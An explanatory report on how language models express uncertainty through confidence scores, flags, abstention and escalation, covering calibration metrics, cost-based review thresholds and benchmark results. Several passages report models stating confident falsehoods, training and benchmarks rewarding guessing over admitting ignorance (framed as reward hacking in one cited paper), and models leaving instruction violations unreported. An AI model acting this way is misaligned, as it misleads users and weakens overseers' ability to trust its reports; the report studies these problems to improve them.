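# Can language models say when they are unsure? The evidence on separate uncertainty flags and their use in products

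## What an "I am unsure" channel is and how to tell whether it works

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so companies that build products on these models add a separate place for signs of doubt, such as a confidence score beside each answer or a "needs review" box. An unsure channel is any such place. An unsure flag is a yes-or-no signal in the channel that marks one answer as doubtful. The aim is to let people check a few answers instead of all of them, which only helps if the doubtful answers are wrong more often than the rest.

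Invoice processing is a typical use. Agno's *Human routing and eval*, a guide to a software toolkit for building AI agents, sets up a model that reads a scanned invoice and fills in the invoice number, vendor, date and total. The model rates each field: high for a value explicit on the document, medium for one inferred from its structure, and low for a guess or a partly obscured value. In the guide's sample output, the number and vendor are rated high and the total medium, while the date is empty and rated low. A few lines of code then look for the word "low" and send the invoice to a human queue if they find it, or straight to the database if they don't. If the date had been legible, this invoice would have entered the database without human review, even though the model had only inferred the total.

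### Forms of the channel

Many products express confidence as a number. The file-storage company Box's documentation page *Confidence level* describes a score between 0 and 1 for each extracted field. Box suggests accepting values at 0.90 or above, verifying those from 0.70 to 0.89 and reviewing anything lower. Each cut-off is a threshold, the confidence below which a system flags an answer, withholds it or hands it to a person. The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost, and Box notes that 0.70 may be enough for tagging a document library but not for financial data from an invoice. Stated confidence is a number that the model itself writes, or a rating such as "likely" that it picks from a fixed list. Researchers also call this verbal or verbalized confidence.

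A flag carries less information than a number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares the two. A small model, Qwen3-8B, solves a problem, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty, and then outputs either a decimal between 0 and 1 or a single high-or-low token. The instructions define "high" as more likely correct than not, so the flag's threshold is 50%. A user who wants to review every answer below 90% cannot identify those answers from the flag alone.

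An "I don't know" option lets a model express doubt instead of answering, which is called abstention. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a related option by replacing the last choice in multiple-choice exam questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. The test is only loosely comparable to abstention, because "none of the above" is itself a claim that the other choices are wrong.

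The channel can also be an action, such as escalation, which means passing a decision to a human instead of acting on it. An agent may have a tool for this. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models make a prediction, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, then showed each model its own prediction and asked it to implement it or escalate. The model never states its confidence, so a researcher has to infer it from how often the model escalates.

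The remaining forms differ in when the model expresses uncertainty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give a confidence score after its answer and another to write the marker "uncertain" during its reasoning. The score covers the whole answer, so it cannot show which step went wrong. The marker appears early enough that searching for evidence can still change the answer.

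The model can also be asked for a report in a separate request after it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its earlier answer, and asks for one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a longer report, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties it met. During training, a separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI attributes almost all unreported violations to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed. Rewarding honesty does little to get such mistakes reported, which is a serious limitation when the concern is factual error.

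### Hedges in the prose and token confidence

Software that relies on a hedge such as "probably" or "might" must find it in the answer and then interpret it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) notes that hedges are coarse, that they overlap, and that their meaning shifts between fields and cultures. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, give an idea of how much interpretation matters. They had GPT-3.5 choose from a fixed list of phrases, then converted the phrases into probabilities using either a survey of 123 people or the measured accuracy of the answers given with each phrase. On science exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.166 with the survey values and 0.064 with the measured ones.

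A separate uncertainty field is easier to read than doubt expressed in prose, but this does not make it more accurate. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. The clues left the answer open in 300 of the puzzles. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these when it could express doubt in prose, in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, the form a program can most easily use. These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode off, and the numeric test counted only a 5 as certain.

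Token confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. It is read from the model's output distribution, so the model doesn't have to be asked for it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that this measures uncertainty about wording, so a claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each. A false claim can also have a high probability because its words fit together. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". The document-processing company LlamaIndex warns its users of a similar effect in its extraction scores. Longer fields score lower because there are many valid ways to write them, and a score of 0.6 does not mean 60% accuracy.

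Another obstacle is that companies offering models over the internet often withhold token probabilities (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). Tian and colleagues instead sampled ten answers per question and counted how often the most common one appeared. Some methods mix the categories. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, asked a model whether its own answer was true or false, then used the token probability of "True" as a second report on that answer.

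### Three separate questions

One test of a channel is whether its reports track correctness. Another is whether the model gives the same report when it sees the same case again. Two runs over 10,000 invoices could each flag 800, with the same share of errors among those flagged, yet flag largely different invoices. The form of the request can also matter. On trivia questions, Tian and colleagues measured a gap of 0.068 between confidence and accuracy when GPT-3.5 gave its answer and confidence together, and 0.131 when they asked for the confidence in a second turn.

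If an agent can post the invoice itself, it also matters whether the model acts on its doubt. In the invoice example, ordinary code reads the rating and routes the document, so the model doesn't make that decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this behavior with an implicit threshold, the level of confidence at which a model escalates to a person half the time. To separate the threshold from the model's own view of its accuracy, they told the model how accurate a simple rule was for each kind of case. The implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. When the chance of being right is between those two figures, GPT-5-mini would usually go ahead, while GPT-5-nano would usually escalate.

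### Measuring a confidence score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the mismatch into one number. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

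ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Papers compute calibration error differently. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Comparing values across these papers is therefore unreliable.

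The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 50% confidence adds 0.25 to the sum, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81. A model that always gives 50% confidence scores exactly 0.25.

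Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it does not measure calibration.

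Three invented models, each right on 8,000 of 10,000 answers, show how far these measures can diverge:

| Confidence the model outputs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% for half the answers and 65% for the rest, with accuracy to match | 0 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 99% for every right answer, 98% for every wrong one | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The model in the top row is perfectly calibrated but useless for review, because any threshold flags either every answer or none. With the middle model, a reviewer who checks the less confident half of the answers finds 1,750 of the 2,000 errors. The bottom model has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet a threshold between 98% and 99% catches every error. Its poor calibration is also easier to fix than the top model's identical scores. A developer with a set of checked answers can map each score to its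 true accuracy, but no such mapping can separate answers that all have the same score.

Xiong and colleagues found a real case close to the top row. GPT-4 answered 93.6% of school mathematics problems correctly and gave 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalations that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. Within single groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

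Much of the method for testing language models in this way dates from 2022 and 2023. In May 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence level after its answers to addition and subtraction problems. On new questions with several right answers each, these levels had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for token confidence (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token confidence did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155. Two months later Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and could judge their own answers reasonably well after seeing a few worked examples. They also trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on trivia and 0.61 on a story-completion task. In 2023 Tian and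 colleagues asked chat models trained on human feedback to state a probability. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token confidence, often with half the calibration error. A month later Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Across eight datasets, most stated scores fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4.

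### Measuring a flag

Once a threshold turns scores into flags, counting is enough. Suppose a model processes 10,000 items, gets 1,000 wrong and flags 800, of which 400 are wrong:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Right | 400 | 8,600 | 9,000 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Flag precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 400 of 800, or 50%. Flag recall, the share of wrong answers that the model flagged, is 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The residual error rate, the share of unflagged answers that are wrong, is 600 of 9,200, or 6.5%. Flagging 800 items at random would have caught about 80 errors and left the residual error rate at 10%, so this flag is better than chance, though it misses most of the errors. Treated as a score with two values, the flag has an AUROC of 0.68.

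The flag's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it works here, because a model that never flagged anything would score the same. Each is correct on 9,000 of the 10,000 items, counting flagged errors and unflagged right answers as correct.

Papers use different names for these quantities. Guo, Gu and colleagues call flag precision "trigger precision" and flag recall "wrong coverage". Before they trained their model to use the marker, trigger precision was 53.5% and wrong coverage was only 15.1%, because the system sent just 128 of 848 wrong answers for a further search. The meaning of "false positive" also varies. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, it means a missed error (a wrong answer that the system trusted), whereas in OpenAI's work on confessions it means a false alarm (a confession to a violation that did not happen).

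Flag precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the same flag still catches 40% of errors and marks 4.4% of right answers, but the model gets only 100 of the 10,000 items wrong, it flags 480 items, of which 40 are wrong. Precision drops from 50% to about 8%, even though the flag separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

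## When a model should flag, and why training rewards guessing

Even a flag with 8% precision can save money. Reviewing 100 flagged answers at $1 each costs $100 and catches eight errors, which is worthwhile if each error would have cost more than $12.50. In general, reviewing flagged answers is worthwhile when the flag's precision is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

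### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju start from two costs. Sending an answer to a person costs c_l, the labor of the review. Acting on a wrong answer costs c_w, and acting on a right one costs nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Review is cheaper when c_l is less than that, which rearranges to:

flag when p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

Suppose checking an invoice costs $1 and posting a wrong one costs $4. The threshold is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. It rises to 90% if an error costs $10 and to 98% if it costs $50. If an error costs no more than checking the invoice, the company should check nothing.

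The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses one in five, a review still costs $1 but removes only 80% of the expected loss, so the threshold in the $4 example falls to about 69%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that, for a model with perfectly calibrated confidence, 1 − c_l ÷ c_w is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost. With a lower threshold, the model acts on some answers that would have been cheaper to review, and with a higher one, the company pays for some reviews that cost more than the errors they prevent. The threshold is unique only if the model gives answers at every level of confidence. If its confidence is always either 65% or 95%, for example, it flags the same answers at a threshold of 70% as at 90%, so both thresholds cost the same.

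The second theorem covers a model whose confidence is off by a constant amount μ, so that it estimates p + μ when its true chance of being right is p. Its expected cost rises as μ moves further from zero in either direction. In the invoice example, a model whose estimates are 10 points too high estimates 80% when the true chance is 70%. That estimate is above the threshold, so the model acts, at an expected cost of 0.30 × $4 = $1.20, when a review would cost $1. In effect, its threshold is a true chance of 65%. A model whose estimates are 10 points too low sends an answer with a true chance of 80% to review for $1, when acting would cost 80 cents on average.

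Small biases do fairly little harm. If answers are spread evenly across the range of confidence, doubling the bias quadruples the total loss, because the model makes the wrong decision about flagging on twice as many answers and the average loss on each one doubles. A developer who knows the bias can also correct for it, in this example by telling the overconfident model to flag anything it rates below 85%. That works only if the bias is the same across tasks. GPT-5-mini underrated itself on loan applications and overrated itself on Wikipedia comments, so no single change to the threshold would correct both biases.

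### Why guessing pays

A model can follow the cost rule only if it expresses doubt, and the usual scoring methods discourage that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that the error rate of a well-calibrated pretrained model should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and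 includes examples of "I don't know".

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with chance p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats declining whenever p is above zero. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses will, on average, score one point more than a model that always declines and give 364 false answers.

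A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

That is the same rule as in the invoice example. Subtracting each cost in dollars from 1 gives a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a review and −3 for an uncaught error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, mostly uses an equivalent scheme that gives partial credit for abstaining, because the incentive is easier to understand with partial credit.

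| | Invoice cost | Score with error penalty | Score with credit for abstaining | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review or "I don't know" | $1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | $4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Answering pays above | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

If an uncaught error costs a company no more than a review does, the company has no use for an unsure channel, and plain accuracy would suit it.

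### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how "I don't know" is scored on ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave it no credit. The nine include SWE-bench, which has 2,294 real software problems and counts a fix as right only if the code passes its tests. They also include Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions and reports calibration error but uses accuracy as its main figure. The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. A fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply with errors.

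Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention matters more in some than in others. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, a task that rarely calls for "I don't know". But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about four older benchmarks, none of which rewards declining to answer.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between data, architectures and training methods, so they may reject a method that lowers accuracy by making a model abstain more. A benchmark shapes a model more directly when developers use it as a training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and a response to a GSM8K problem earns nothing unless it contains the right number.

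Human preferences add to the pressure to guess. Many developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings of answers, then train the language model to score well with it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference.

Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can reward the wrong behavior. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

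| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but if one point were deducted for each error, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. The accuracy gap is also weak evidence of a difference in knowledge. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

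### Objections to the incentive argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a language model must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. On this view, the model never chooses between guessing and declining, so changing the rewards cannot fix the problem.

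The objection is right about the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a model can learn when to produce it. The SimpleQA results suggest that GPT-5-mini had learned, to some degree, to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered nearly all the questions it had declined, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had declined.

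A more serious objection is that the proof shows which response earns the highest expected score, but not how much of any real model's guessing comes from its training rewards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, capability (the model cannot retrieve the fact) and incentive (training rewarded it for not abstaining), but don't separate them in an experiment. The paper's own design compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally bad at retrieving an answer in both, but the honest response differs.

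### A stated penalty, and changes in grading

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple method for reducing errors in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a rubric, the method lowered accuracy for all four models, and GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%. When the rubric deducted a point for each error, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removes many errors.

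When the question included the rubric, the method improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the method there. When the model's answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. With a penalty of 3 points and without the double-checking method, every model had a negative average score, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at that penalty means fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The models may instead have estimated their chances well but not applied the threshold, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

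The 2025 paper acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. But without a threshold, the best behavior is undefined. The paper notes that no single model will then be best in general unless it is always right.

Grading has changed somewhat since that paper. In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reports scores from −100 to 100, with zero meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A model therefore improves its expected score by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues note a similar "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and regard its 50% threshold as better than a threshold of zero but not right for every use.

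The test now also counts toward a prominent overall ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%. This limits the effect on incentives, because guessing can only help accuracy, which has the larger weight.

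### What "flag if unsure" leaves open

The AA-Omniscience prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes, tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. This ranks the two outcomes but does not set a confidence threshold for answering, so a model that declines below 50% and one that declines below 90% both follow the instruction.

"Flag if unsure" has the same gap because it sets no threshold for "unsure." Suppose two models each estimate a 70% chance that an invoice total is right. One posts the invoice because its threshold is anything above 50%, while the other flags it because its threshold is 90%. Both have followed the instruction. Flagging is the cheaper choice in the invoice example, where an error costs four times as much as a review, but the prompt didn't include that information.

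A prompt can supply that information. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models with some prompts that only offered "I don't know" as an option and others that also stated the points at stake. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 100, so a model should answer only if it is more than about 99% sure. The model can still misjudge its chance of being right or fail to apply the threshold.

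Inconsistent flags can therefore have three causes. The confidence signal may be poor, so the model rates wrong answers as highly as right ones. The threshold may differ between models or prompts, so the same level of doubt leads to a flag in one product but not in another. Or the model may apply its threshold noisily, flagging an invoice in one run and posting it in the next even though the document and instructions are the same.

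Flags alone often can't show which cause is responsible. By the second theorem, a model that overrates itself by 10 points and uses a 75% threshold flags exactly the same answers as a well-calibrated model with a 65% threshold. To separate the causes, a researcher has to measure the model's confidence separately or supply it from outside, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did when they told models how accurate a simple rule was. They found that a model's estimate of its own accuracy was a poor guide to its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B overrated its accuracy yet escalated readily. For several models, the escalation rate did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that these models either responded to something besides accuracy or made noisy escalation decisions.

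Repeating the same request tests for noise more directly, but the number of changed flags does not measure how much the noise costs. In the invoice example, acting on an answer with a 76% chance of being right costs 96 cents on average and reviewing it costs $1, so it hardly matters if the flag changes from run to run. But reviewing an answer with a 95% chance of being right wastes 80 cents on average, and acting on one with a 40% chance wastes $1.40.

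## How well stated confidence predicts correct answers

The cost rule requires a probability, and in many products the only one available is the number the model writes beside its answer. Researchers test these numbers by asking the model questions with known answers and comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, a test of this kind, came out in July 2026. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They keep the questions private to keep the answers out of training data. Each of four categories has 50 questions. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematics questions are calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible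 wrong option. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word from a well-known book. Unknowable questions ask for facts that a model cannot find out, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The researchers asked each model to respond in JSON, a format that software can read directly, giving its answer as a letter from A to D and its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. They told the models that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. When a response contained no usable answer, the researchers gave it a random letter and 25% confidence, because leaving out such responses would have favored models that refuse hard questions.

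The table shows the four best scores, the five worst and the score for guessing. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
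| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Calibrated guessing | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five models did worse than calibrated guessing, which means picking a letter at random and always stating 25% confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would also do worse, with a Brier score of 0.24, even though it is perfectly calibrated and far more accurate than a guesser. The last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was somewhat informative, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done about as well by stating the same confidence every time, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite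 would have done much better that way. The column also shows that accuracy accounts for more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's leading score, while Claude Opus 4.6, the other leader, owes more to confidence that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. In practice this is a yes-or-no flag, since a threshold of 40% would pick out almost the same answers as one of 75%. The model's accuracy barely rose with its confidence, so the flag did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The prompt may have contributed to the lower cluster by naming 25 as the number for a guess. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same prompt but used the whole range, and its accuracy followed its confidence closely.

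On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to give 25% as their confidence but were right far more often than that. The answer options may have contained clues, because someone who has never seen the kiosk can still guess which colors are likely. This underconfidence does little harm when the confidence is used to flag answers for review. With the 75% threshold from the invoice example, an answer with a 40% chance of being right and one with a 25% chance should both go to review.

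The human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The paper gives this person's accuracy as 88% on mathematics, 92% on spatial questions, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. Those figures average 66%, not the 70.5% it reports overall, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The gap of 0.002 between the volunteer and the two best models is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.006 for Claude and 0.012 for Gemini. The three runs used the same 200 questions, so they can't show how the ranking would change with a different set.

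Refusals make some models' scores harder to interpret. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Across all the models, most refusals came on word-lookup questions, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers assigned the 25% confidence recorded in those cases.

### Harder questions and longer reasoning

ConfidenceBench combines its categories into one score. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, instead compared results across five public datasets. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, four reasoning models that came out between December 2024 and February 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering.

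The models were more than 90% accurate and well calibrated on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Their accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on StrategyQA, whose questions don't spell out the reasoning steps. It was below 40% on SimpleQA. The models were poorly calibrated on these last three sets.

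Accuracy explains this pattern better than the type of question does. Mei and colleagues describe the models as well calibrated on recalling facts and poorly calibrated in expert domains, but SimpleQA tests recall of facts, and calibration on it was poor. The models usually stated confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. Like GPT-4's constant 100% on school mathematics, such ratings look well calibrated only where accuracy is high. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was about −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four models. Good calibration on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model will lower its confidence on a harder one.

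*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Kimi K2 was right 23.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.726. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 96%.

More reasoning had mixed effects. Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little, and calibration error rose more than accuracy did. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, they became more confident as effort increased, perhaps because extra reasoning can make a wrong answer look better supported.

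On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. Accuracy rose by less than two points, so most of the improvement probably came from better confidence estimates. High effort brought no further improvement, with a score of 0.121.

Mei and colleagues also gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws and give a new confidence rating, without changing the answer. In one case, the first session gave a wrong date with 75% confidence, and the second lowered that to 20%. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

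### Clicks on a screen

A computer-use agent operates software by looking at a screenshot and deciding where to click. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested the basic step, in which the model receives an instruction and a screenshot and outputs the coordinates of one click. The click counts as correct if it lands inside the target. They measured how well different signals, including the confidence the model states with its click, separate correct clicks from wrong ones.

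The average AUROC for stated confidence was 0.539 for two open models that specialize in clicking, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. It was 0.597 for two general open models and 0.684 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The commercial models differed widely. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC was 0.82 for Gemini, 0.67 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude. Without Gemini, the group's average falls to 0.61, about the same as the average for the general open models. Results on single datasets ranged from 0.478 for Claude on one to 0.966 for Gemini on another.

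Gemini's best result should be treated with some caution. Its confidence ratings split the clicks into two groups. Of the 125 clicks it rated very likely to be right, 95% were right, compared with 2% of the 148 it rated certain to be wrong. Few models ever rate their own answers as certain to be wrong. Gemini also left out the confidence rating in about half of its calls, and it mixed two coordinate systems in about a tenth of the calls that included a click. Kumar and colleagues say they recorded missing ratings as missing, and they treat the ratings as a genuine signal of whether a click was right. But if the low ratings came mostly from malformed responses, a simple format check would have caught the same errors.

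The researchers also sampled five more clicks for each instruction and counted how many landed near the first. Of the eight methods tested, this one was best at detecting errors in six of the 12 combinations of commercial model and dataset, and stated confidence was best in the other six. Repeated sampling takes more computation, but it doesn't depend on the model's rating of its own answer. The benchmark covers only single clicks, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a longer task.

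### Models released since summer 2026

Developers publish little about calibration. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026), the GPT-4 technical report was the last from a major model release to include calibration curves. Most evidence on newer models therefore comes from outside researchers, and its results vary greatly from task to task.

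The best results come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Most of the models in its June tests were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, averaged 87.5% confidence but 58.3% accuracy. In July, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.073 and 0.070, compared with 0.098 for the best June model.

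GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence predicted correct answers much less well when the model had to research them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of question answering by agents, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. It rated nearly every answer 90 or more, so a confidence threshold has little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test, but it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

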